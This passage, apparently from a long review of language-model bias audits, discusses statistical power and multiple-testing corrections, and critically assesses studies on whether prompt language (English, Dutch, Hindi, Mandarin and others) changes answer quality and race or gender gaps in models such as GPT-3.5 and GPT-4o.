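The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that an audit would usually find. Auditors commonly set it at 2.8 standard errors. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap were exactly that large, random variation would push the estimate below the threshold about half the time. If the true gap were 0.84 standard errors larger, the audit would detect it 80% of the time.

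In Vohra and Ravikiran's lending rankings, the standard error was 0.047 positions, so the minimum detectable effect was about 0.13 positions (2.8 × 0.047). Detecting the 0.067-position gap from the charity experiment would require halving the standard error, which would take about four times as many rankings because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings. The triage test would need about 12 times as many.

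### Thirty-six tests at the 5% level

At the 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive when no effect exists, so 36 such tests produce 36 × 0.05 = 1.8 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. An auditor who ran 36 comparisons and published only the significant ones would therefore usually have something to report, even if the model had no bias.

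The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a p-value must be below 0.0014 to count as significant. Holm's method, which Facchini used, applies the same limit to the smallest p-value, 0.05/35 to the second-smallest, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its limit. Vohra and Ravikiran used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is designed to keep false positives to about 5% of the results an audit reports as significant. Its limit for the second-smallest p-value is twice the limit for the smallest, its limit for the third-smallest is three times as large, and so on.

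Correcting for multiple tests can also hide real effects. Vohra and Ravikiran found a 0.045-point advantage for Black applicants in lending, three times its standard error (p ≈ 0.003). That would be convincing from a single test, but 36 independent tests with no real effects would produce at least one p-value that small about 10% of the time. The hiring result was in the same direction, so a slight preference for Black applicants in the ratings remains plausible.

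Geiger and colleagues corrected for multiple testing twice, first multiplying each p-value for pronouns by 48, the number of tests, and then requiring the result to be below 0.0005 instead of the usual 0.05. With the first correction alone, the gap in women's favor when the manager asked would have been significant for two of the four versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's January 2024 release ($339) and GPT-4o ($551).

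## Whether English prompts receive more favourable outputs

English prompts don't consistently get higher ratings, more approvals or better financial decisions, and in some tests German, Russian or Dutch prompts do better. However, chat models usually give more accurate and complete answers in English than in other languages.

No published audit seems to have varied gender, race and prompt language in both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that English gets more favourable outputs. The evidence for this claim comes from separate studies, most of which tested one of these models, or a successor, on a single task. A few audits come close to testing it directly. Fleisig and colleagues used both models but compared varieties of English. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) covers gender and race in GPT-4's answers in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish, but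 it measures how biased the answers are, and an answer can be less biased in English without being better for the person concerned. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) covers gender, race and religion in four languages, but its scores give the size of a preference, not its direction. Young and Matthews have drafted translations for their pain audit but have left the cross-language test to future work.

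The separate studies also measure different things. A correct answer to a medical question benefits almost anyone who asks it, but it is less clear who benefits when a model rates a text as happier or holds out for a higher payment.

### Health questions in four languages

*Better to Ask in English* (Jin, Chandra and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence about GPT-3.5. The researchers took 2,070 health questions from three English datasets that included expert answers, and translated the questions into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 answered every question in each language, then acted as the model judge by comparing its own answers with the experts'. The table totals the results across the three datasets.

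| GPT-3.5's answer compared with the expert's | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and is more comprehensive and appropriate | 1,857 (90%) | 1,651 (80%) | 1,599 (77%) | 1,124 (54%) |
| Agrees, but is less comprehensive and appropriate | 119 (6%) | 237 (11%) | 242 (12%) | 586 (28%) |
| Neither agrees nor contradicts | 83 (4%) | 153 (7%) | 163 (8%) | 249 (12%) |
| Contradicts | 11 (0.5%) | 29 (1.4%) | 66 (3.2%) | 111 (5.4%) |

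Answers were best in English and worst in Hindi. Most of the difference came from less complete answers, but answers that contradicted the expert were also about ten times as common in Hindi as in English.

Jin and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 was 5.82 times more likely to answer incorrectly in the three other languages than in English. This figure averages nine ratios, one for each language in each of three datasets. The ratios vary widely because GPT-3.5 so rarely contradicted the expert in English. In one dataset, it contradicted the expert 47 times in Hindi and three times in English, a ratio of 15.67. In another, it did so once in Spanish and three times in English, a ratio of 0.33.

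Scientific American's *Chatbots Struggle to Answer Medical Questions in Widely Spoken Languages* gives the share of unacceptable answers as 10% in English, 20% in Spanish, 23% in Chinese and about 45% in Hindi. These figures match the share of GPT-3.5's answers outside the table's top row, so they include answers that agreed with the expert but were less comprehensive. Such answers, which lacked some detail but would not have misinformed a patient, made up more than half of the "unacceptable" answers in Hindi.

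Jin and colleagues had medical experts check 103 of the decisions GPT-3.5 made as judge in each language. The experts agreed with about 94% of them in English, 95% in Spanish, 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi. They saw the model's label and reasoning before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. The check was also weakest in Hindi, where the gap was largest, because Jin and colleagues found only one expert for each batch of answers.

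Still, the judge's errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between English and Hindi. If the checked answers were typical, and every disagreement in Hindi was over an answer that the judge should have put in the top row, the share of Hindi answers in that row would rise from 54% to about 70%. That would be 20 percentage points below English.

GPT-3.5 also did better in English than in Chinese and Hindi in two further tests. When Jin and colleagues asked the same question ten times, its answers resembled one another less in Hindi than in English, by up to half on some measures. It was also worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in Chinese and Hindi. Spanish was close to English in both tests, so the disadvantage is not the same for all other languages.

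### Replies to patients in English and Turkish

Newer models show a similar gap in tasks where tone matters as well as accuracy. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) wrote 60 messages from imaginary patients about problems such as pain, appearance and cost. They sent each message in English and Turkish to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three orthodontists working in Turkey scored the replies from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

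Gemini left 48 of its 60 Turkish replies unfinished, and Ozcan and Allaf did not score these. GPT-4o and Claude finished all their replies but scored lower in Turkish than in English on every quality.

| Quality | English minus Turkish, GPT-4o and Claude (points) | Agreement between raters (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.69 | about 0.55 |
| Accuracy | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Respect for the patient's own decisions | 0.38 | about 0.55 |
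| Comprehensiveness | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Safety | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Personalisation | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The six scores averaged 0.40 points lower in Turkish for GPT-4o and 0.29 lower for Claude. Ozcan and Allaf also report an overall language difference of 2.71 standard deviations (Cohen's d). By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

But the d of 2.71 reflects a difference of only 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The d is large because the replies' average scores varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points (0.41 / 2.71). The comparison also includes Gemini's English replies, which scored highest, but none of its Turkish ones. For the two models with complete data in both languages, the difference was 0.34 points.

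The evidence is stronger for empathy than for accuracy, because the raters hardly agreed about which replies were more accurate. Their agreement was low partly because they gave nearly all replies a 4 or 5, which lowers this measure of agreement. But if all three had found the Turkish replies clearly less accurate, that alone should have raised their agreement.

The raters didn't know which model had written a reply, but they could see its language and may have had different expectations of how a Turkish reply should sound. Length may also have mattered, since longer replies generally scored higher and GPT-4o's replies averaged 288 words in English but 190 in Turkish. Ozcan and Allaf report that the gap remained after they adjusted for length, but word counts are a poor basis for this adjustment because one Turkish word often expresses what takes several in English.

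### Election questions in English and Spanish

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organization, ran a larger test with facts that its researchers could check (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). They asked six models 20 questions about elections in each of ten American states, once in English and once in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones about how to vote, and five were leading questions built on false or misleading claims.

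On the ordinary questions, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. All six models did worse in Spanish, but by very different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 89% to 82%, and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. Each model answered only 150 ordinary questions in each language. If the answers were independent, GPT-5.5's drop is about 1.8 standard errors and could be due to chance, while Muse Spark's is about four.

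Nearly two-thirds of the overall decline came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. Outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. The gap was especially wide on the question of whether a voter could vote by mail, which the models answered accurately and completely 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish.

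The models refuted the false or misleading claims in the leading questions almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%). De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose well-known controversies that journalists had already covered in detail, so the models may do worse with newer or more local rumours.

A voter who reads both English and Spanish would therefore do better to ask about voting procedures in English, but would lose little by checking a well-known rumour in Spanish. The advantage of English may not extend to other subjects. American states publish their election rules mainly in English, and the models might not answer questions about voting in Mexico any better in English.

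De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once, so the results may also understate or overstate the gap for a particular model. The comparison between languages is more reliable than one based on a model judge alone, because analysts coded the answers to ordinary questions against official information, then compared the pairs with the largest language differences side by side.

### Reasoning problems and translated instructions

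English also has an advantage in problems with a single right answer. In *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo was more accurate in English than in Chinese in 18 of 21 causal-reasoning scenarios. The largest difference was 33 percentage points, for problems about the average effect of a treatment. This difference doesn't depend on a rater's expectations of how a good answer sounds, unlike the empathy scores for Turkish replies.

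English instructions may not help if the text they refer to is in another language. *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023) describes a small test in which ChatGPT judged whether texts were positive or negative. It got 21 of 30 German texts right with German instructions and 17 with English ones. It got 20 Spanish texts right with Spanish instructions and 17 with English ones. The instruction language made no difference to its accuracy on French or Italian texts.

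The paper reports a p-value of 0.03 for the German result, which looks too low. The relevant test, McNemar's, uses only the texts that ChatGPT got right with one set of instructions and wrong with the other. With a difference of four correct answers, the exact two-sided version can't give a p-value below 0.125. The result is weak evidence that German instructions are better, but it gives users no reason to switch to English instructions for German text.

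### Attitudes to mental illness in English and Chinese

An answer can also be less favourable in the attitude it expresses. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B questionnaires that psychologists use to measure stigma about mental illness. They presented each item 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. On all seven measures, GPT-4o's answers showed more stigma on average in Chinese than in English.

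| What the questions measure | Scale | GPT-4o in English | GPT-4o in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that most people look down on former patients | 1 to 7 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| Personal stigma about mental illness | 1 to 7 | 4.39 | 4.44 |
| Reactions to a described person with symptoms | 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 2.92 |
| Belief that most people stigmatize depression | 1 to 6 | 2.21 | 2.73 |
| Personal stigma about depression | 1 to 6 | 1.33 | 1.55 |
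| Shame about seeking psychological help | 1 to 5 | 2.33 | 2.86 |
| Stigma among health professionals | 1 to 5 | 1.75 | 2.20 |

Qwen3 also scored higher in Chinese on six of the seven measures and showed no difference on the seventh. The pattern appears in both an American and a Chinese model, so it is unlikely to come from one company's choices.

Two of the measures are about what most people believe. Xu and Hu cite earlier research that found more stigma about mental illness in East Asian societies, so a higher score on these two measures could accurately reflect public opinion where people speak Chinese. The other measures are better evidence of an unfavourable attitude because they cover the respondent's own views, such as whether depression is a sign of personal weakness.

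Xu and Hu's significance tests appear to count every repetition as a separate observation, although they ran the main test at temperature zero, where repeated answers are often the same. This makes small differences look more certain than they are. When they raised the temperature to 1, GPT-4o's 0.05 difference in personal stigma about mental illness disappeared, but scores on the other six measures remained higher in Chinese.

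In the first of two practical tasks, the models decided whether a conversation contained stigmatizing content. GPT-4o caught 46.6% of the stigmatizing conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese. The difference was larger for Qwen3, which caught 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. Missing more stigma in Chinese is a disadvantage if a company uses the model to moderate conversations.

In the second task, the models judged from a social media post whether someone's depression was minimal, mild, moderate or severe. GPT-4o underestimated the severity in 43 posts only when prompted in Chinese and in 11 only when prompted in English. It overestimated the severity in 19 posts only in Chinese and in 38 only in English. Someone with severe depression would be better off with the English prompt, because an underestimate could delay help. For mild cases, prompts in both languages tended to produce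 overestimates, but these were smaller in Chinese.

Both tasks used English material that Xu and Hu had translated into Chinese, so the translations may have weakened some of the cues. With a second translation method, the differences were in broadly the same direction but varied in size.

### The price of an hour's wait

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to accept or reject, on a user's behalf, a refund for waiting an hour after arriving for an appointment. They varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

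| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |

Switching from English raised the amount in 16 of 18 cases. The exceptions were GPT-4o and Claude in Chinese.

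A higher figure doesn't mean the user gets more money, because the business sets the offer and the model only decides whether to accept it. Suppose a user values an hour's wait at €8. If the offer is €6, GPT-4o will probably accept it when prompted in English and reject it when prompted in Dutch, so the Dutch prompt serves the user better. If the offer is €9, the English prompt serves the user better, because GPT-4o will probably still reject the offer when prompted in Dutch.

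A higher threshold could be an advantage in a negotiation. A business that kept raising its offer until the model accepted would pay a user prompting in Dutch about twice as much as one prompting in English. But the business might give up first, and a model that refuses €1,000 for an hour's wait, as Llama did in Chinese, is clearly not helping most users.

GPT-4o's amounts also changed when Cedro and colleagues reworded the English prompt. The amount fell from €5.32 to €2.49 when the user asked in the first person, and to €3.23 when the model had to explain its reasoning before deciding. Both changes are larger than the difference between English and French. They used only one translation per language, so they can't separate the effect of the language from that of the translation's wording.

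Gender made much less difference than language. GPT-4o's amount was €6.39 for users described as female and €6.15 for users described as male. Mentioning gender raised the amount by more than this €0.24 difference.

### Ratings and approvals that favour other languages

The main evidence against a general preference for English comes from ratings of how happy a writer sounds. In *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis*, Buscemi and Proverbio (2024) wrote 20 short texts with mixed or sarcastic messages, such as one saying that the food was good but the writer spent the night in the bathroom. They translated the texts into nine other languages, had native speakers check them, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and two other models to rate the writer's mood from 1 to 10.

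Some texts are happier than others in any language, so Buscemi and Proverbio compared each rating with the average for the same text:

language score = average over the 20 texts of (rating in that language ÷ average rating of the text across languages)

A score above 1 means that the model rated texts as happier in that language than on average across all ten languages. If it gave a text 6 in German and the text's average was 5, that text would contribute 1.2 to the German score. Dividing by the average gives more weight to rating changes in unhappy texts, since a rise from 3 to 4 is an increase of a third, while a rise from 8 to 9 is an increase of an eighth.

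English wasn't among the languages with the highest ratings for either model. GPT-3.5 Turbo generally gave higher ratings in German, Polish and Russian, and lower ones in French, Italian and Japanese. GPT-4 gave higher ratings in German, Russian and Chinese, and lower ones in Spanish, Italian and Japanese. Polish ratings were above average in GPT-3.5 Turbo but slightly below average in GPT-4, so a language's advantage may not carry over from one model to the next.

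Buscemi and Proverbio also collected ratings from 62 volunteers who were native speakers. Polish, Portuguese and Chinese speakers gave higher ratings than average, while English and Russian speakers gave lower ones. GPT-4 gave higher ratings in both Chinese and Russian, which matches the native speakers' ratings for Chinese but not for Russian. This comparison is only suggestive, because there were about six volunteers per language on average.

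Some of the differences may come from the translations. In the published list, one English text describes eating where the neighbourhood bullies hang out as a "great idea". The Chinese version replaces the bullies with neighbours, which removes the reason to read the text as sarcastic. The Japanese version of a text about an unremarkable-looking hotel omits the pleasant surprise at the end. These changes would tend to raise the Chinese score and lower the Japanese one, which matches GPT-4's results, but two texts out of 20 are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

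A more positive rating doesn't necessarily benefit the person who wrote the text. If a model rates a hotel's German reviews as more positive, the hotel benefits, but it may overlook a dissatisfied German guest's complaint.

Approval decisions test more directly whether English prompts receive more favourable outputs, since an applicant is almost always better off being approved. GPT-3.5 was far more likely to approve Huijzer and Chen's requests in Dutch than in English, which is evidence against the claim. This is the largest level effect on a decision about people in any of these studies.

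English prompts can also receive more favourable outputs when a model approves or rejects work. In *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-4o assessed whether work met a list of requirements. The average score was 44.7 with English prompts, 44.0 with Hindi, 40.5 with Turkish and 26.3 with Arabic. The Turkish score was not significantly lower than the English one. Other model judges have given lower scores with English prompts than with other languages.

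### How much of the claim survives

The table lists the direction of each result. "English" means that English prompts got the better output on that measure.

| Study | Model | Measure | Languages compared with English | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Quality of health answers | Spanish, Chinese, Hindi | English |
| *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Accuracy on causal reasoning | Chinese | English in 18 of 21 scenarios |
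| *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* | ChatGPT | Accuracy with translated instructions | French, German, Italian, Spanish | No advantage for English |
| Ozcan and Allaf | GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 | Quality of replies to patients | Turkish | English |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and five others | Accurate and complete election answers | Spanish | English |
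| de la Fuente and colleagues | GPT-5.5 and five others | Refuting misleading claims | Spanish | Almost equal |
| Xu and Hu | GPT-4o, Qwen3 | Stigma about mental illness | Chinese | English (less stigma) |
| Cedro and colleagues | GPT-4o and five others | Payment accepted for an hour's wait | French, Dutch, Chinese | Usually lower in English, with no clear winner |
| Buscemi and Proverbio | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rating of the writer's mood | Nine languages | Highest in German, Polish, Russian |
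| Buscemi and Proverbio | GPT-4 | Rating of the writer's mood | Nine languages | Highest in German, Russian, Chinese |
| Huijzer and Chen | GPT-3.5 | Probability of approval | Dutch | Dutch |
| *Multilingual Prompt Localization for Agent-as-a-Judge* | GPT-4o | Score given to work | Arabic, Hindi, Turkish | English over Arabic, no clear difference from the others |

The evidence that English prompts receive more favourable outputs is strongest for factual questions. GPT-3.5 and several newer models answered these more accurately or completely in English than in the other languages tested, by margins that ranged from small to very large. The table's only GPT-4 result is for rating a writer's mood, and English had no advantage there.

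The evidence suggests that English prompts get better answers, but not that they get more favourable decisions. GPT-3.5 would probably have answered a health question better in English than in Hindi, but it would have been more likely to approve a loan request in Dutch than in English.

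## How race and gender gaps change with the prompt language

GPT-3.5 was far more likely to approve requests in Dutch than in English, whoever made them. The language-by-group interaction measures whether it also treated groups more unequally in one language than in the other. Audits have found such interactions for both race and gender, but the language in which models are most biased varies with the group, the kind of test and the model.

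### Decisions in English and Dutch

Huijzer and Chen took the 70 scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had used to test Claude 2.0, removed the American details and translated the texts into Dutch with a language model. A reviewer checked the translations. The people in the scenarios were men and women aged 25, 45 or 65, with one of six backgrounds: African American, European American, Mexican, Dutch, Moroccan or Turkish. Some prompts stated the person's gender and background, and others implied both with a name.

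The table shows results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The gender columns show a woman's odds of a yes as a multiple of a man's, estimated from the regression. The race columns show the difference in the average probability of a yes between African Americans and European Americans, in percentage points.

| Model and signal | Women's odds, English | Women's odds, Dutch | Race gap, English | Race gap, Dutch |
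|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, stated | 1.21 | 1.32 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5, name only | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o, stated | 1.11 | 1.10 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, name only | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

When the prompt stated gender and background, both models favoured women and African Americans in both languages. Switching to Dutch more than doubled GPT-3.5's race gap and increased GPT-4o's by about half. Women's advantage grew in GPT-3.5 but not in GPT-4o. When the prompt gave only names, the race gap was at most about one point in either language and was no larger in Dutch, so an audit that used only names would have missed the increase.

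GPT-3.5's race gap is larger in Dutch than in English regardless of the scale used to measure it. African Americans' odds of getting a yes were 1.17 times those of European Americans in English and 1.46 times in Dutch. But Huijzer and Chen fitted a separate regression for each language, which doesn't test whether the difference between the languages could be due to chance.

Despite the larger gap, European Americans also did better in Dutch. When the prompt stated their background, GPT-3.5's average probability of answering yes for them was about 54% in English and 79% in Dutch.

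Huijzer and Chen report their largest gender gap, 10.61 percentage points in favour of women, for GPT-3.5's Dutch answers when the prompt stated gender. The equivalent gap in English is 5.2 points. Both figures exclude requests that nearly always got a yes or nearly always got a no. This left 19 of the 70 requests in Dutch and 29 in English, so the two averages cover different sets of requests, and the difference between them does not cleanly measure how the gender gap changes with language.

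The filter can also make a gap look much larger. For GPT-4o in Dutch, it increases the stated-race gap from 3.7 points across all 70 requests to 19.5 points across the ten that remain. The larger figure describes borderline cases, where a small preference can change the outcome, but ten requests are too few to show how the model treats such cases in general.

### Summaries and instructions against bias

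Huijzer and Chen also had both models summarize the requests. They used a script to hide the words that revealed a person's identity, then asked for a decision based on the summary. If a model had picked out more favourable facts for women, their summaries should have been more likely to get a yes. Of 64 coefficients for gender, background and age, only one was significant, for age in GPT-3.5's English summaries. About three would be significant by chance alone. The original texts contained plenty of facts, so there was little need to fill gaps with stereotypes.

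Huijzer and Chen tested five instructions meant to reduce bias in the decisions. The most effective one combined rules about equal treatment, the role of an unbiased expert and a step-by-step procedure. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average (for example, from 10 points to about 7). In English, every instruction reduced GPT-4o's gaps, but not every one reduced GPT-3.5's. The instructions worked better when the prompt stated the person's identity (an average reduction of 15%) than when it gave only a name (9%).

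*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) audited GPT-4o and four other models with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Telling the models to be neutral about gender did not meaningfully change their preference for women, but removing the name eliminated nearly all of it. However, the software used to hide personal details triggered GPT-4o's content filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests.

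*Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) examines texts by 12 models in English, French and Chinese. Removing direct references to a person's identity made the identity much harder to predict in English and Chinese but had far less effect in French, possibly because French grammar often reveals gender.

### Local names and local universities

A model might favour local people when the prompt is in their language. Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, had the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 score fictitious applicants from 1 to 100 on how likely it would be to invite them to an interview. The applications were for 1,920 real vacancies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and the instructions, vacancies and CVs were all in Dutch. Each vacancy got 18 CVs that were identical except for the name, which signalled one of nine ethnic groups and one of two genders, making 34,560 applications in total.

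Applicants with Dutch names scored highest. Those with White American names averaged 0.96 points less, Arab names 1.41, Turkish names 1.75, Black American names 1.84 and Eastern European names 2.42. If an employer had invited everyone who scored at least 60, about 75% of applicants with Dutch names would have got an interview, compared with 69% of the others.

Lippens interprets the penalty for White American names as a sign that the prompt language matters, because White Americans are also a majority group in their own country. This is plausible, but the audit had no English version for comparison. GPT-3.5 might have favoured Dutch names because the jobs were in Flanders, and would then have done the same with vacancies written in English. Running the same CVs in both languages would separate the two explanations.

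The 0.88-point gap between White and Black American names is less likely to come from the prompt language, since both sets of names are American. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar gap in English when they asked GPT-3.5 to rate résumés, but not when they asked it about interviews, which is what Lippens asked about. The two audits therefore don't show whether the gap is the same in Dutch and English.

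There was no significant gender gap on average, although one appeared in some occupations. Women scored about 2.2 points below men for site manager jobs and 2.5 points above them for jobs selling clothing accessories. Based on the regression coefficients, Turkish women scored 1.17 points below Turkish men and 2.03 below Dutch men. Lippens misreads the regression and reports these gaps as 1.78 and 1.17 points, respectively.

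GPT-3.5 favoured Dutch people in only some tasks. In the audit by Huijzer and Chen, when it answered in Dutch, it was about 1.3 percentage points more likely to say yes for European American names than for Dutch ones. Dutch people were also slightly behind when the prompt stated the person's background. A preference for local names may therefore depend on whether the decision is about a local job.

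Evidence of local favouritism is stronger in advice about universities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to advise a student choosing among three universities and to score each out of ten. They repeated this with hundreds of sets of three universities, in six languages. In one example, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points when prompted in English and 10 when prompted in Chinese.

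The table shows how far each country's average score in its own language exceeded its average across all six languages.

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| United Kingdom | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| China | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| South Korea | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Germany | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Japan | 0.29 | 0.17 |

When prompted in English, GPT-4 showed almost no favouritism towards American and British universities, but it still favoured Chinese universities when prompted in Chinese and Korean ones when prompted in Korean. Liu and colleagues also found local favouritism in advice on travel and moving to a new city, mainly for East Asian countries. The models ranked the countries in a similar order, although the size of the favouritism varied.

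The number of extra points also depended on whether the prompt asked for reasons. When Liu and colleagues asked only for scores, GPT-3.5's extra points for China fell from 0.68 to 0.19, while GPT-4's extra points for Japan rose from 0.17 to 0.46.

They also varied the student's gender and concluded that GPT-4's local favouritism was stronger for women in most languages other than English. But in their own figures it was stronger for women only in Chinese (0.45, compared with 0.42 for men) and weaker in Japanese, French, German and Korean. GPT-3.5 fits the claim better, since it gave Korean universities an extra 0.65 points when the student was a woman and 0.30 when the student was a man.

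A student choosing between universities at home and abroad could get different advice from the same model by asking in a different language. The model can favour a different country in each language, so neither language is more biased in general.

### Emergency calls in English and Mandarin

The police-dispatch audit shows most clearly why languages can't be given a single ranking from least to most biased. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey and colleagues had eleven models, including GPT-5.2, read transcripts of invented emergency calls and rate the urgency of each from 1 (no police response needed) to 5 (an immediate specialized response). Five calls tested religion by adding a detail such as Islamic dress, five tested gender by swapping a man and a woman, and five tested race by describing the suspect as Black instead of giving no race.

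| Detail changed | Average effect in English | Average effect in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.133 | 0.128 |

Neither language showed larger effects in all three categories. Gender had about twice the effect in Mandarin, while race had about twice the effect in English. An overall average can't establish which language is more biased, because the result depends on which categories the auditor includes. Across gender, race and religion, the average effect is slightly larger in English. Without religion, it is larger in Mandarin, at about 0.10 compared with 0.09 in English.

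Guey and colleagues found that the average effect went the same way in both languages in nine of the 15 calls and opposite ways in three, while the other three showed no effect in either language. Prompt language therefore mostly changed the size of the effect. For example, the models rated a report of being followed home at night as more urgent if the victim was a woman, by 0.27 in English and 0.37 in Mandarin.

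In the race version of that call, describing the suspect as Black lowered the urgency by 0.22 in English and by 0.11 in Mandarin, though the Mandarin result was not statistically significant. A less urgent response may be better for an innocent suspect but worse for the caller, so it isn't clear which language's output is more favourable.

Nearly all of the bias appeared in calls where the right level of urgency was unclear. The average effect was 0.207 in these calls and 0.015 in calls about violence in progress, which the models treated as urgent regardless of who was involved. If an auditor had tested only clear-cut emergencies, English and Mandarin would have looked equally fair.

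The race result comes mainly from two of the five calls, since the other three showed no clear average effect in either language. Language may also not be the only cause, because the interpreter who translated the calls replaced the locations and institutions with Chinese ones. Describing a suspect as a Black man may convey different information in a Chinese city than in an American one. These doubts apply to any claim that one language is more biased than the other, so they don't justify ranking the two.

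### Is Spanish more biased than English?

Tests of stereotypes give similarly conflicting results. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *MBBQ*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and six other models in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. They used multiple-choice questions about two people, one of them from a stereotyped group, and kept only stereotypes that native speakers recognized in all four languages, which meant leaving out race. They also asked the same questions with ordinary first names to check whether a model was biased or just worse at answering questions in a given language.

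Where bias differed significantly between languages, it was generally strongest in Spanish and weakest in English or Turkish. The most accurate models showed no significant difference in bias between languages, although their accuracy still varied.

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result for Spanish. They tested two versions of Meta's Llama 3, one trained to follow instructions and one not, in English, Spanish and German. They asked each to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off, varying the friend's pronouns and country of origin. Both versions spread the jobs more evenly across genders and countries in Spanish than in the other two languages. The researchers suggest a possible reason, which is that Spanish speakers often leave out pronouns and this might make a model pay less attention to them, but they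 did not test it.

The result for the version without instruction training may partly reflect how many jobs it suggested in each language: about 45,000 in Spanish, 19,000 in German and 8,000 in English. The researchers measured bias by how far the jobs were from an even spread, and a small sample looks more uneven by chance. Dividing the English jobs among 22 occupational categories, 25 countries and four sets of pronouns left fewer than four jobs per combination on average. The instruction-trained version suggested more jobs in English than in Spanish, so sample size doesn't explain its result.

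An even spread of job suggestions also doesn't mean the suggestions are better for anyone. A model that recommended cleaning jobs equally to everyone would score well. The two studies could both be right about Spanish, because they used different models and one measured answers about stereotypes while the other measured job suggestions.

### Two tests of GPT-4

Even for a single model, the ranking of languages by bias can depend on the test. In *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, Liang and Mahmoud gave GPT-4 two tests in Arabic, Chinese, English, French and Spanish. In one, the model answered questions from BBQ, the English dataset on which MBBQ was based. In the other, it matched words, for example by pairing "Julia" or "Ben" with words about weddings or offices.

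On the BBQ questions, bias was generally higher in Arabic and Spanish and lower in Chinese and English. On the word test, bias was high in English, while gender and religious bias were low in French. An auditor might therefore recommend English after using only BBQ, but French after using only the word test.

The BBQ scores have a further problem. For questions with enough information to answer, the score is:

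bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers that name one of the two people) − 1

A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. GPT-4 showed only slightly more gender bias in Arabic than in English. It scored 0.60 in Arabic, which means that about 80% of its answers fitted the stereotype, and 0.53 in English, or about 77%.

Both scores may also be too high. In the full BBQ dataset, the correct answer fits the stereotype half the time, so a model that answers 90% of the questions correctly could give at most 60% stereotyped answers and score at most 0.2. Yet GPT-4 answered more than 90% of the nationality questions correctly in every language and scored 0.50 or higher in most of them. Liang and Mahmoud used only the first 100 questions on each topic, and the correct answer probably fit the stereotype in more than half of these. If so, GPT-4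 got a high bias score partly for giving correct answers.

This problem affects every language, so it doesn't by itself explain the differences between them. But together with machine translation and the small number of questions, it makes the ranking of the languages unreliable.

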